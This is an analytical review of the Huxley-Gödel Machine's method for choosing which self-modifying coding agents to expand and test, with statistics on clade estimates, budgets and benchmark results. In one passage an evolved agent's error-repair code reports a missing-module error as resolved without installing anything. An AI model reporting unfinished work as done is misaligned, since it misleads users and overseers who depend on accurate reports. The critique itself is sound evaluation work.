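The size of this effect depends on how unevenly the tests are divided among the agents. Suppose the true pass rates of B and its two children match their measured rates of 45, 65 and 70 percent. With 20 tests each, the clade average is 60 percent. If the three agents then receive 5, 20 and 35 more tests, respectively, the average rises to about 63 percent, still 7 points below the best agent's rate. The effect is also limited because HGM tests an agent only on tasks it has not yet attempted. On a set of 60 tasks, the best agent eventually runs out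 of new ones, and if all three agents complete the set, the average returns to 60 percent.

Unequal testing also biases the agents' recorded averages. An agent that is unlucky at first gets few further tests, so its average stays too low, while a lucky agent gets many more tests, which bring its average closer to its true success rate. The recorded averages therefore tend to be somewhat too low. HGM's parallel version has an opposite bias, because easy tasks finish first and inflate the scores of agents with few results.

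Other systems that use the clade score don't necessarily share this bias toward strong agents. The University of Cambridge's *Who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) uses Thompson sampling on clade scores to choose which agent to test. Such a rule often tests a weak agent that has strong children, as it would B in the worked tree, and the weak agent's results lower the clade average.

At best, the soft maximum approximates the highest score currently in the clade. The estimate doesn't account for the remaining budget or future modifications, except that the schedule narrows all the beliefs. HGM's case for using it to estimate CMP therefore depends on the correlation study.

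### Overlapping clades

Each test counts toward the clades of the tested agent and all its ancestors, so the beliefs about those clades share data. In the worked tree, HGM has run 140 tests, but the seven clades' test counts add up to 340. HGM still draws from the beliefs as if they were independent.

As a result, one agent's luck also affects its ancestors' estimates. Suppose the child that solved 14 of 20 has a true pass rate of 60 percent, so two of its passes were luck. Those two passes raise its score by 10 points, B's estimate by 3.3 points and the root's by 1.4.

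The overlap also gives a lineage extra draws. Suppose a parent, its only child, and an unrelated agent without children have each passed 12 of 20 tests. Sampling then selects the parent or the child about 65 percent of the time. DGM's formula favors large lineages in a similar way.

Lai and colleagues object instead that HGM gives distant descendants as much weight as close ones. After many edits, an agent's code may have little in common with its distant ancestor's, so its success is weaker evidence about that ancestor. They therefore multiply a descendant's results by 0.8 for each generation between it and the ancestor. This changes little in the worked tree, where B's estimate falls from 60 to 59 percent and A's rises from 38 to 40. The effect is larger in deeper trees, where results from a descendant five generations away get about a third of their full weight.

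Removing the discount made their heuristics 5.0 percent worse on the 50-city problems and 0.1 percent worse on the packing problem. However, their printed procedure adds each result in full to every ancestor and then sums over the descendants again with the discount. Taken literally, this counts a result from three generations away almost three times, although the discount is meant to give distant results less weight. If their program works the same way, the experiment provides little evidence about the discount.

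### Weak early descendants

A good agent can become unlikely to be expanded again because its first few children are weak. In the worked tree, A solved 12 of 20 tasks, but after two weak children its chance of another expansion is below 1 percent. Those children may show that A is hard to improve, or only that the two edits were bad.

A cannot easily recover. If it keeps passing 60 percent of its tests, it will need another 70 tests to raise its clade estimate to 50 percent. On a set of 60 tasks it has only 40 left, and passing 60 percent of those would bring the clade to 47/100. Any further increase would have to come from descendants, and A is very unlikely to get new ones while its estimate is low.

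HGM's test allocation usually limits this problem, because weak children get fewer than 20 tests each. If HGM had stopped testing A's children after one pass in five tests each, A's clade would stand at 14/30, or 47 percent, instead of 38 percent. The problem is most serious when a team tests every agent on the same large set of tasks and then applies the clade estimate to the results. Such a team could sensibly discount weak descendants or always reserve a share of expansions for high-scoring agents.

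### A generous start for new agents

The belief about an untested agent is flat, with a mean of 50 percent. On the 60 SWE-bench tasks, where HGM's starting agent scored 40 percent and the best final agent 56.7, that mean is about right. On Polyglot, the starting agent scored 20.3 percent and the best final agent 30.5, so an untested agent looks far better than any agent the search has produced.

Compare a new agent with a clade that has passed 15 of 60 tests. These are the chances that the new agent's draw is higher at the start of the schedule:

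| New agent's results | Chance of beating the 15/60 clade |
|---|---|
| No tests | 74% |
| One failure | 55% |
| Two failures | 42% |
| Three failures | 31% |

The schedule makes this worse because it multiplies the starting pass and failure along with the real results, so late in the search the estimate for a barely tested agent narrows without new evidence. With a quarter of the budget left, the estimate for an untested agent is Beta(4, 4), as if it had passed three tests and failed three. The agent now beats the 15/60 clade 92 percent of the time, and with one failure it still wins 69 percent of the time.

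How often this affects expansion depends on which agents can become parents. The paper's procedure expands only if "expandable parents" exist, but Wang and colleagues do not define the term. The sampling step as printed includes every agent in the tree. HGM's code builds on DGM's, in which a modification starts from the log of a failed task, so an agent with no recorded failure probably has no log to start from.

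*Mendel Gödel Machine*, whose system keeps HGM's sampling rule but adds new ways of modifying agents, states that the ordinary kind of modification requires at least one failed task. If the chosen agent is not eligible for any kind, the system runs another test instead of an expansion. An untested agent has no failed tasks, so it cannot become a parent through ordinary modification. But a single failure qualifies it, and its sampled value is then still higher than the 15/60 clade's more often than not.

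Starting with an optimistic estimate for new agents is reasonable, because they have to be tried, but the amount of optimism should not depend on how hard the benchmark is. A team whose agents pass about 25 percent of tasks could start each belief at Beta(1, 3), which has a mean of 25 percent, and apply τ only to the real test results.

### Comparison with Monte Carlo tree search

Passing results up a tree is also the central idea of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games such as Go. It repeats four steps. Starting from the current position, it follows promising moves down the tree, adds a new position at the end, estimates that position's value (traditionally by playing the game to its end), and adds the result to every position along the path. The common rule for choosing a move, known as UCT, takes the one with the highest value of

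Q + C × √(ln(N + 1)/n)

where Q is the average result after the move, n is how often the search has tried it, N is how often the search has visited the current position, and C sets the strength of the bonus for rarely tried moves.

HGM's counts work like the last of the four steps, but the two methods differ mainly in how they choose where to grow the tree. Monte Carlo tree search walks down from the root and compares only siblings, whose clades never overlap. HGM compares all agents at once, so B competes with its own children and can be chosen for a third child. On the worked tree, a search that used Thompson sampling but walked down from the root to an agent without children would give the 14/20 child about 62 percent of the expansions, the 13/20 child about 37 percent, and B none. A game position has a limited number of moves, so a search can try them all and move on. Because an agent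 can modify itself in any number of ways, a search that walks down the tree needs an extra rule for when to give an old agent another child.

Every agent in HGM's tree is a finished product that the search could return, whereas a position in the middle of a game is only a step toward a result. HGM tests each agent directly, and it can test an existing agent without adding a new one. Wang and colleagues add that Monte Carlo tree search usually aims for high rewards over the whole search, while only the final agent matters in HGM.

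UCT's bonus works poorly in searches with few tests. Lai and colleagues point out that, at 95 percent confidence, the statistical bound behind it allows an error of 78 points in either direction after three tests, which is too wide to be informative about a score between 0 and 100. After 15 tests, the bound still allows an error of 35 points. A Beta belief is narrower because it uses the numbers of passes and failures.

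The clade-based method was compared with an earlier system that uses UCT, with 1,000 evaluations and three runs for each. On problems with 100 cities, heuristics from the clade-based search produced routes 9.2 percent longer than the best known ones, compared with 11.8 percent for the earlier system. With 200 cities, the figures were 11.3 and 13.7 percent. The earlier system did slightly better with 50 cities, at 9.7 percent against 10.4. The two systems differ in more than the sampling rule, and on the 50-city problems, performance suffered most from removing a component that stops the search from expanding weak branches at all.

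## Dividing the budget between new agents and more tests, and picking the final agent

HGM computes its clade estimate entirely from test results, so its choice of parent depends on which agents it has tested and how often. For example, weak children lower their parent's estimate less if HGM soon stops testing them.

Tests also supply the failures that an agent learns from. In He's description of DGM's procedure, a parent on Polyglot always works on a task it failed or left unanswered. On SWE-bench, it sometimes gets a general goal instead. One such goal, to stop submitting empty patches, is available only if at least 10 percent of the parent's tests ended with one. A parent with 15 tests needs only two empty patches to qualify, which could easily be bad luck, while a parent with 60 tests needs six.

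SICA and DGM test each child as soon as they make it, so they never choose between creating a new agent and testing an old one again. HGM runs one test at a time, so it makes that choice at every step. The system in *Mendel Gödel Machine* does the same, but first tests the starting agent on the benchmark.

### When to make a new agent

HGM makes a new agent whenever

N^0.6 ≥ m

where N is the number of tests so far and m is the number of agents in the tree. Otherwise it runs another test. A tree of 10 agents gets its eleventh after 47 tests, and a tree of 50 gets its next after 679. The gap between new agents grows from about 8 tests to about 23 over that stretch.

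With 800 tests, 800^0.6 is about 55, so the tree ends with about 55 agents and an average of 15 tests each. With 8,000 tests, the budget of the HGM team's largest run, it ends with about 220 agents and an average of 36 tests each. Ten times the budget gives four times as many agents and two and a half times as many tests per agent. Other exponents would divide the same budgets as follows. The standard error is for an agent with a success rate near 50 percent and the average number of tests.

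| Exponent | Agents after 800 tests | Tests each | Standard error, points | Agents after 8,000 tests | Tests each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 14 | 55 | 7 | 36 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 28 | 28 | 9 | 89 | 89 |
| 0.6 | 55 | 15 | 13 | 220 | 36 |
| 0.7 | 108 | 7 | 18 | 540 | 15 |
| 0.8 | 210 | 4 | 26 | 1,326 | 6 |

HGM chooses between expanding and testing with a condition that contains only counts, although Wang and colleagues call the choice adaptive. Unless no agent is eligible to be a parent, the timetable is the same however good or bad the new agents are.

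The condition comes from work on bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, without knowing their average payoffs. *Algorithms for Infinitely Many-Armed Bandits* (2008), by Wang (not the HGM paper's first author), Audibert and Munos, studies the case with more arms than the player could ever try. It assumes that the chance of a new arm's average payoff being within ε of the best possible is roughly proportional to ε^β. A large β means that near-best arms are rare. If average payoffs are spread evenly up to the maximum, β is 1.

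The exponent follows from balancing two losses. The best of K arms typically falls short of the best possible arm by about K^(−1/β), which over n plays costs n × K^(−1/β). Trying out K arms costs something proportional to K, ignoring logarithms. The two are equal when

K = n^(β/(β + 1))

An even spread gives an exponent of 0.5, and HGM's 0.6 corresponds to β = 1.5. If β is below 1 and the best possible average payoff is below its maximum of 1, the rule is n^(β/2) instead. Wang and colleagues use 0.6 in all their experiments without relating it to β. A team could estimate β from the scores in an old archive, though noise would blur the upper end of the distribution, which is the part that matters.

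Three features of the original problem do not carry over to a search for one agent.

In that bandit problem, the player wants a high total payoff, so each play of a bad arm is a loss. In HGM, a failed test uses no more of the budget than a passed one, and only the final choice matters. *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits* (Carpentier and Valko, 2015) studies this second kind of problem. The player must sample few enough arms to tell which is best, but enough to have a good one among them. The best exponent may differ between the two problems.

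**A new arm costs one play.** HGM's limit of 800 tests doesn't count the cost of the self-modification that produces each new agent. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (SIFT; Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) puts one self-modification at $0.12 and a 50-task Polyglot evaluation at $6, so making an agent in SIFT costs about as much as running one test. SICA's modifications can take an hour of a more expensive model's time, so a lower exponent would make sense there.

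Wang, Audibert and Munos designed the growing set of arms for a player who does not know how many plays there will be. A player who does know can fix the number of arms in advance. HGM has a known budget and uses it to sharpen its sampling, but its expansion condition does not take the budget into account. In a run of 800 tests, the condition still calls for six new agents after test 678, the last with about five tests left. An agent that new can hardly be the final pick unless it passes nearly every test, and it will have no descendants.

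Whether 55 agents are too many depends on how evenly the system tests them. Suppose the agents' true pass rates are normally distributed around 50 percent with a standard deviation of 6 points, and ignore inheritance. Testing 13 agents on about 60 tasks each and picking the top scorer yields an agent about 6.9 points above average. Testing 55 agents on 15 tasks each yields one only 5.7 points above average, because the noisier scores outweigh the benefit of having more agents to choose from. But if the system gives all 55 agents five tests each and then divides the other 525 tests among the best 11, the chosen agent is about 8 points above average. HGM's exponent is therefore reasonable only with a rule that quickly moves tests away from weak agents.

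### Which agent to test

HGM chooses the agent to test by Thompson sampling on each agent's own record, with the same sharpening factor τ as for expansion.

Early in a run, an established agent might have passed 12 of 20 tests while a new agent has no results. The new agent's draw would then be higher 41 percent of the time. One failure reduces that to 18 percent, two to 8 percent, and three to 4 percent. After nine failures in a row, the case Wang and colleagues use to criticize the older systems, it is about 0.1 percent. If the new agent instead passes its first test, the figure rises to 64 percent.

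That saves many tests on broken agents, but it also delays testing of good agents that are unlucky early on. An agent that solves 60 percent of tasks in the long run fails its first two tests 16 percent of the time, and then it isn't tested again for a while. With dozens of agents in the tree, losing a few good ones is acceptable. Wang, Audibert and Munos similarly argue that their own method can tolerate missing some good arms because there are others to discover. The argument is weaker if good agents are rare, or if the unlucky agent is the only one with some important change.

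### Running in parallel

One test of a coding agent can take up to an hour, the time limit in HGM's main comparison, so running tests one after another would take weeks. Wang and colleagues used a parallel version of HGM in all their experiments, in which each processor runs its own loop. When a processor finishes a test or a modification, it adds the result to the shared record, reads the updated record, and starts its next step without waiting for slower tasks to finish. As a precaution, the expansion condition also takes into account tests and modifications still in progress.

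HGM starts by expanding the initial agent five times in parallel. Its schedule calls for new agents most often at the start, but they take time to build, so the first few to finish would otherwise get all the early tests. The five expansions put HGM ahead of this schedule, and with six agents in the tree, it adds a seventh only after 20 tests. They also mean that HGM modifies the initial agent five times regardless of its test results.

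Running tests in parallel also causes the bias that Wang and colleagues report toward agents whose easy tasks finish first. Suppose the system starts ten tests of one agent together. The agent passes five easy tasks within ten minutes and fails five hard ones after fifty. For the forty minutes in between, its record is five out of five, so it looks far better than it is. Agents with few results therefore received more tests than they would have in a sequential run, and their results also raised the estimates for their ancestors.

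Wang and colleagues barely saw the bias once an agent had more than 50 tests. But most agents get fewer than that. A budget of 800 tests can give 50 to at most 16 agents, and the average agent gets 15. A simple fix would be to count only tests that started at least one time limit ago, since all of those have finished, whether easy or hard. The system would then act on information up to an hour old, which seems a minor drawback in a run that lasts many hours.

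### Picking the final agent

When the budget runs out, some agents have been tested far more than others, so the highest pass rate is a poor guide to which agent is best. An agent that passed 8 of 10 tests has a higher rate than one that passed 40 of 60, but much less evidence behind it. HGM picks the agent with the highest ε percentile of belief about its pass rate, which Wang and colleagues call the best-belief agent. If ε is low, this percentile is a pass rate that the agent very probably exceeds.

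| | 8 of 10 | 40 of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured pass rate | 80% | 67% |
| 50th percentile of belief | 76% | 66% |
| 10th percentile | 58% | 58% |
| 1st percentile | 43% | 52% |

The second agent wins clearly at the 1st percentile, the two are level at the 10th, and the first agent wins at any higher percentile.

Theory supports this cautious choice. The algorithm in *Adaptive Algorithms for Infinitely Many-Armed Bandits* (2025) recommends the arm with the highest lower confidence bound, a value that the arm's true average is unlikely to fall below. The proof works because a good arm, once tested enough, has a lower bound that no poor arm can match.

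The formula in the HGM paper does something else. It selects the agent with the highest value of

I_ε(1 + passes, 1 + failures)

where I is the regularized incomplete beta function. This function gives the probability that the true pass rate is below ε, while a percentile is its inverse, the pass rate below which a given share of the belief lies. Maximizing the printed quantity favors bad agents. With ε = 0.5, it is 0.03 for the agent with 8 of 10, 0.005 for the one with 40 of 60, and 0.97 for an agent with 2 of 10, which would win.

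Wang and colleagues set ε to 1. The probability of a pass rate below 1 is 1 for every agent, so the printed formula gives every agent in the tree the same score. The prose definition also produces a tie if ε is read as a fraction, because the 100th percentile of every belief is a pass rate of 1. Both the conference version and the October 2025 version print this formula and value. The most plausible reading is that ε = 1 means the 1st percentile and that the formula should contain the inverse function. Under that reading, an implementation should evaluate the inverse at a probability of 0.01.

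Even the 1st percentile gives limited protection against a short lucky record. An agent that passes seven of seven tests has a 1st percentile of 56 percent, above the 52 percent of the agent that passed 40 of 60. Passing ten of ten gives 66 percent. New agents often have such records if easy tasks finish first, so the system must at least wait for all running tests to finish before it picks. Requiring a minimum number of tests for every finalist would be safer still.

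In their main comparison, Wang and colleagues picked the final agents of DGM and SICA by plain average score. This matters little for SICA, which tests every agent equally, but more for DGM, which tests some agents more than others. SICA's own pseudocode returns the last agent instead of the best one and, as printed, never tests that last agent.

### The same tasks or random ones

HGM gives each agent tasks at random from those it has not yet attempted. Fu and colleagues object that an agent can score well merely because it drew easier tasks, and that a single test is too noisy to guide the search. In their system, each new agent must first pass four easy tasks, which screen out broken agents. Those that pass join a queue to be tested on the same 50 tasks. Until a new agent's results arrive, the system uses its parent's score. The search can expand an agent before its evaluation is complete,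 because a language model ranks agents early by comparing their code.

The objection is sound, and the effect can be large. Suppose every agent solves the easy half of the tasks 90 percent of the time and the hard half 10 percent of the time. With 15 random tasks, the standard error of an agent's score is about 13 points, much of it from the mix of easy and hard tasks. If all agents face the same 15 tasks, the mix cancels out in comparisons, which leaves a standard error of about 8 points per agent. Getting that precision from random tasks would take about 42 tests per agent.

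This hurts HGM more when its task set is large. Two agents with 15 tests each from a set of 60 share fewer than four tasks on average, but two agents that finish the set have faced the same tasks. Random draws therefore harm the barely tested agents most and the leaders least. Fu and colleagues describe HGM as sampling from the full Polyglot benchmark of 225 tasks, but the scores in HGM's main comparison suggest a smaller set, since 20.3, 25.4, 27.1 and 30.5 percent match 12, 15, 16 and 18 out of 59. The objection is stronger for the run on all 500 SWE-bench tasks, where agents averaged 36 tests.

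A fixed set of tasks makes comparisons fairer, but it doesn't remove luck, and the search can adapt to those tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that DGM's best Polyglot agent gained 24 points on the 50 tasks used in the search but only 16.5 points on the full benchmark, from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

Fu and colleagues found a worse case in their own runs on Terminal-Bench, which used a fixed set of 50 of the 89 tasks. The starting agent solved 14 of the 50. The top scorers from two searches, one with the code-comparing model and one without it, each solved 19. Over three full evaluations, those two agents averaged 28.1 and 29.2 percent, and the starting agent averaged 29.2, so the ten-point gain on the search tasks disappeared. Luck alone could explain that gain. If 20 agents all truly solve 28 percent of tasks, the best score among them on 50 random tasks would average about 40 percent, and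 somewhat less on a fixed set. HGM's low percentile would not have helped, because it doesn't change the ranking when every agent has the same number of tests.

Testing agents one task at a time saves the most testing when many children are bad, as in DGM, where about half could no longer edit code. A common task set helps most when agents have similar scores, as the leaders usually do late in a search. A system can do both by shuffling the tasks once and giving them to every agent one at a time in that order. It can then compare an agent that has taken 15 tests with one that has taken 40 on the 15 tasks they share. The order should mix easy and hard tasks throughout, because otherwise new agents will look better or worse than old ones only because they have taken just the early tasks.

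The final agent should be chosen using tasks that the search did not use. In a run of 800 tests, HGM's schedule produces about 49 agents by test 650. Stopping the search there would mean giving up about six later agents, which have little chance of being chosen, and would leave 150 tests, enough to run the three best agents on 50 new tasks each.

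## Whether clade-guided search finds better agents

HGM might still find better agents than DGM and SICA, despite the weaknesses in its parts. Wang and colleagues, the HGM team, compared the three systems, giving each 800 test runs per benchmark.

### The comparison at 800 tests

All three searches started from the same agent, which Wang and colleagues adapted from DGM's published code. The agent runs a single loop of model calls, with one tool for editing files and another for running shell commands. The experiment did not use SICA's original agent, so it compares search procedures rather than complete systems.

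On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 made the modifications and the cheaper GPT-5 mini attempted the benchmark tasks. On Polyglot, a Qwen3-Coder model with 480 billion parameters made the modifications and one with 30 billion attempted the tasks. A benchmark score therefore measures how well a scaffold works with the weaker model, while the scaffold's skill at self-modification depends on how well it works with the stronger one. For example, a tool that prevents a common GPT-5 mini mistake may not help GPT-5. This probably makes the score a worse guide to self-modification skill than it would be if one model did both jobs.

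The results were as follows, with the number of solved tasks in parentheses.

| | SWE-bench Verified | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% (24 of 60) | – | 20.3% (12 of 59) | – |
| SICA | 50.0% (30 of 60) | stopped early | 25.4% (15 of 59) | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% (32 of 60) | 1,231 | 27.1% (16 of 59) | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% (34 of 60) | 517 | 30.5% (18 of 59) | 347 |

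Wang and colleagues do not state the size of their Polyglot set, so the counts assume 59 tasks, which fits all four scores. Fu and colleagues compared HGM's 30.5 percent with the 31.1 percent that their own system scored on all 225 tasks. They also retested HGM's starting agent on the full benchmark and got 20.0 percent, so the two sets seem about equally hard for that agent. But a 0.6-point lead across different task sets does not show that their system is better.

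SICA's SWE-bench run broke down after 360 tests, when its self-modification steps repeatedly exceeded the model's input limit, possibly because SICA's agents read the whole archive. SICA therefore used only 45 percent of the budget, but its score of 50 percent was just two tasks below DGM's.

### How much a two-task lead is worth

HGM's agent solved two more tasks than DGM's on each benchmark, a lead of 3.3 points on SWE-bench and 3.4 on Polyglot. Leads this small could be due to chance. If the agents had faced separate random samples of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 9 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot. They faced the same tasks, so the true error is somewhat smaller. But even in the case most favorable to HGM, where the agents' results differ on only two tasks per benchmark, HGM's agent would have a one in four chance of solving both of those tasks if the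 two agents were equally good.

Across both benchmarks, HGM solved 52 of 119 tasks, DGM solved 48 and SICA solved 45. HGM's lead over DGM is 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of up to 6.4. HGM came first on both benchmarks, but if the three systems were equally good, each would have about a one-in-nine chance of doing so.

These figures account only for chance in testing the final agents. The search also depends on chance, since one good edit early in a run can shape the rest of it. Wang and colleagues report a single result for each system on each benchmark and describe no repeated runs in the paper or its appendices.

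Repeated runs by other teams suggest how much results vary from run to run. Fu and colleagues repeated one of their Polyglot searches three times with the same settings, and the final agents scored between 32.0 and 35.6 percent on the full benchmark. That 3.6-point range is slightly wider than the gap between HGM and DGM. Zhang and colleagues ran DGM on Polyglot three times, and the scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If HGM varies as much, the difference between a single run of each system would have a standard deviation of 3.3 points, almost exactly the gap that Wang and colleagues found. A team would need eight or nine runs of each system to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

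The evidence for improvement over the starting agent is stronger. HGM's agent solved ten more SWE-bench tasks and six more Polyglot tasks than the starting agent did. Some of this gain may still be luck, because Wang and colleagues do not say whether they tested the final agents afresh. If the scores include tests from the search, they are somewhat too high, and more so for a system that picks its winner from more candidates.

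### Too many differences at once

Wang and colleagues present the comparison as a test of their hypothesis that the clade estimate leads to more effective self-modifications. But HGM and DGM also differ in how they sample parents, schedule tests and new agents, use their processors, and pick the final agent. Any of these differences could have produced the two-task lead or masked a larger effect of the clade estimate.

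The systems also made different numbers of modifications, because the budget limits only the number of tests. HGM's schedule produces about 55 agents in 800 tests. SICA could produce only about 13 on Polyglot, and it had produced about six on SWE-bench when it broke down. DGM's total could be anywhere from about 13 to 80, depending on how many children it stopped testing after ten tasks. HGM therefore had roughly four times as many chances as SICA to make a good edit on Polyglot, and nine times as many on SWE-bench.

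An experiment could easily isolate the effect of the clade estimate by running HGM unchanged except that the expansion step would use each agent's own passes and failures instead of its clade's. The reverse experiment would replace the agent's score in DGM's formula with the clade pass rate. Wang and colleagues report neither experiment in the main text or the appendices. The difference might be hard to detect. In the earlier worked tree, Thompson sampling gave the two strongest agents 88 percent of the expansions with clade results and 82 percent without them.

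The paper's examples of evolved code do not supply the missing evidence. Wang and colleagues highlight an agent that carries out several modifications in one step, and they argue that this creates "arbitrary levels of meta-improvement". But the change they print only adds a function for repairing errors, and the function does not always repair them. When a Python module is missing, it notes that it would install the module, then reports the error as resolved without installing anything. They do not measure whether this agent's later modifications were better.

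HGM's advantage in CPU time is much larger than its advantage in accuracy. DGM used 2.4 times as many CPU-hours as HGM on SWE-bench and 6.9 times as many on Polyglot, where SICA used 1.6 times as many. Each run included 800 tests, so the average CPU time per test on Polyglot was 26 minutes for HGM, 43 minutes for SICA and almost three hours for DGM.

The figures count allocated hours, which include the time a processor sits idle until the slowest test in a batch finishes. Each task has a one-hour limit, so if each test occupies one processor, most of DGM's three hours must be waiting time. HGM's parallel version avoids this wait.

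This saving is useful in practice and is probably the best-supported result of the comparison, but it does not depend on clades. DGM's formula could also run asynchronously, with each processor drawing a parent based on whatever results were available. The saving is also weak evidence about the cost of model calls, which depends mostly on the number and length of the tests, and all three systems had the same limit of 800 tests.

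### The larger run

Wang and colleagues also ran HGM for 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, again using GPT-5 mini for the tests. For this run, they removed the starting agent's file-editing tool, leaving it only the shell, and raised the time limit from one hour to five. The starting agent solved 266 tasks (53.2 percent), and the final agent solved 307 (61.4 percent).

Luck is unlikely to explain the measured gain of 41 tasks, or 8.2 points. A budget of 8,000 tests is enough to test 16 agents on the full set. If all 16 were exactly as good as the starting agent, the luckiest would score about 4 points too high. HGM's timetable produces roughly 220 agents, and even if the system could test them all in full, the luckiest would score only about 6 points too high.

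So HGM can improve an agent that is already decent. We don't know whether it does so better than other rules, because Wang and colleagues did not run DGM or SICA at this scale. DGM's rule, or Thompson sampling on each agent's own results, might have gained as much from ten times the budget.

### Tests on other benchmarks

Wang and colleagues tested the final agent from the large run on SWE-bench Lite to check whether it had merely adapted to the tasks used in its search. SWE-bench Lite is a different selection of 300 tasks from the same original benchmark, of which 93 also appear in SWE-bench Verified and 207 do not. The researchers compared the agent with SWE-agent, a coding agent designed by people, which had the highest officially checked score on SWE-bench Lite in September 2025. The task counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

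| Agent and model | 207 unseen tasks | All 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, GPT-5 mini | 34.8% (72) | 44.0% (132) |
| SWE-agent, GPT-5 mini | 39.6% (82) | 47.6% (143) |
| HGM's agent, GPT-5 mini | 40.1% (83) | 49.0% (147) |
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 48.3% (100) | 56.7% (170) |
| HGM's agent, GPT-5 | 48.8% (101) | 57.3% (172) |

HGM's agent solved 11 more of the unseen tasks than its ancestor, a gain of 5.3 points with a standard error of up to 4.8. Subtracting the two columns shows that it solved 64 of the 93 shared tasks and its ancestor 60, a gain of 4.3 points. The gain was no larger on tasks from the search than on new ones, so there is no sign that the agent's improvements fit only the tasks it evolved on.

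Wang and colleagues describe the result as human-level agent design. With the same model, HGM's agent solves one more task than SWE-agent on the unseen tasks and four more on the full set, so "level" is a fair description. The last two rows compare different models as well as different scaffolds, so they provide much weaker evidence about the design.

Wang and colleagues also tested HGM's agent on SWE-bench-Live, a benchmark of more recent issues that models are less likely to have seen in training. With GPT-5.1 Codex mini, the agent solved 27.0 percent of the Lite version, compared with 24.7 percent for the previous best entry on the leaderboard. They give no score for the starting agent with that model, so it is unclear how much of the result is due to the evolved scaffold and how much to the model.

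These tests support the claim that HGM's final agent is good. They do not show that the clade rule was responsible for finding it, since an agent found by greedy search or by luck could transfer just as well. Evaluating the rule would require comparing the final agents from several rules on the same new benchmarks, preferably with several runs of each rule.

### HGM in another team's hands

*Mendel Gödel Machine* reports new runs of HGM as the baseline for its own system, which gives agents more evidence when they modify themselves. In HGM, the agent sees one failed attempt at a task. In the Mendel system, it may also see two of its own attempts at different tasks, or another agent's attempt at the same task. Each run had 200 tests and 24 modifications. The paper includes no new runs of DGM on real benchmarks, so its results cannot show whether HGM beats DGM.

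The table gives the number of solved tasks.

| Model and benchmark | Starting agent | HGM | Mendel system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | 41 | 44 | 47 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Polyglot (59 tasks) | 30 | 46 | 55 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B-A3B, SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | 20 | 24 | 25 |

(The paper calls the second set Polyglot-60, but its percentages again fit 59 tasks. In one passage of its appendix, the Mendel system's score in the first row is 61.7 percent, while the tables have 78.3 percent, or 47 tasks.)

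An outside team confirmed that HGM can improve a starting agent, finding gains in every run. The gains ranged from three tasks to 16, although the search procedure was the same. On Polyglot, HGM gained 27 points in the outside team's run with a quarter of the tests, compared with 10 points in its original run with an older model. The model and the starting agent's weaknesses evidently affect the gain far more than the choice of selection rule, which changes the result by only a few points.

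The Mendel system's nine-task lead on Polyglot is also evidence about how much the choice of parent matters, because the system sometimes overrides the parent chosen by HGM's clade rule. Both systems sample agents for expansion by this rule, but when the Mendel system compares two agents on a task that only one of them solved, it modifies the one that failed, even if the rule picked the other. It uses this kind of comparison for 45 percent of modifications when all three kinds are possible.

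That lead comes from one run of each system, and the paper's ablations are another reason to be cautious about it. Without the comparison of an agent's own attempts, the system's final agent solved 47 of the 59 tasks. Without the comparison between agents, it solved 44. HGM, which has neither comparison, reached 46. If each comparison helped by itself, both reduced versions should have scored between HGM's 46 and the full system's 55. Perhaps the two comparisons only work well together, or perhaps the full system found its final agent by luck. The agent itself is certainly good, since it also solved 210 of the 225 tasks in the full benchmark.

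HGM's result on Polyglot also depends on few tests. The agent it returned had passed about 10 of 14 tests by the end of the search. With 14 tests, the standard error is 12 percentage points, so a slightly different sequence of tasks could have led HGM to return another agent.

The Mendel team also tested the evolved agents on other benchmarks. HGM's Polyglot agent had gained 16 tasks on the benchmark it evolved on. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of longer repairs, it solved 8, while the starting agent solved 10. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual, it solved 26, one more than the starting agent. Its improvements apparently helped with short exercises but did little for work on large repositories. Wang and colleagues ran a less demanding test on SWE-bench Lite, which has the same kind of task as SWE-bench Verified.

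HGM's SWE-bench agent did better when the Mendel team kept the benchmark and changed the model. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it solved 36 of 60 tasks, compared with 30 for the starting scaffold. With the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it solved 42, compared with 27. The starting scaffold solved fewer tasks with Pro than with Flash, which suggests that it suited Pro badly. Part of the 15-task gain may come from fixing that.

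### A simulation in which every agent edits equally well

DGM appears in the Mendel paper only in a simulation, alongside versions of HGM and the Mendel system. A simulated agent is a string of 100 bits, each either right or wrong, which stand for features of a scaffold. There are 200 tasks. Each depends on five of the bits, and an agent solves it only if all five are right. An agent with d wrong bits therefore has an expected pass rate of

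((100 − d)/100)^5

which is 59 percent with 10 wrong bits, 33 percent with 20, 8 percent with 40 and 0.03 percent with 80. In the last case almost every test fails, so the results can hardly tell one agent from another.

In the DGM and HGM versions, an edit has a 25 percent chance of repairing a wrong bit and a 5 percent chance of damaging a right one, whichever agent makes it. Each test or edit uses one unit of a run's 500-unit budget. The Mendel team repeated every setting 100 times, far more than anyone has managed with real agents.

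Because all agents edit equally well, they differ only in how many bits are wrong and which ones. An agent with fewer wrong bits passes that head start on to its children. The true pass rate is therefore a nearly ideal guide for choosing parents, and the mismatch that HGM's designers describe can arise only from noisy tests. No low-scoring agent has a hidden ability to produce good descendants, so a clade estimate cannot find one.

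The two versions do differ in how they use their budget. The simulated DGM keeps five agents and tests each of them ten times per generation. Each generation uses at least 50 units before any edits, so a run has room for nine full generations, and a line of descent can gain at most one edit in each. The simulated HGM tests an agent between three and 20 times before first editing it, which leaves room for about 24 to 125 edits. This setup is harsh on DGM, because the real system keeps a growing archive instead of five agents and does not retest its old agents in every generation.

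The paper shows the DGM and HGM results only as charts, without figures for the gap between them. Any lead HGM has in this simulation must come from how it allocates tests and edits, including the lower noise it gets from pooling results. This could also explain its two-task leads on the real benchmarks, where it also tested weak agents less and may have made more modifications.

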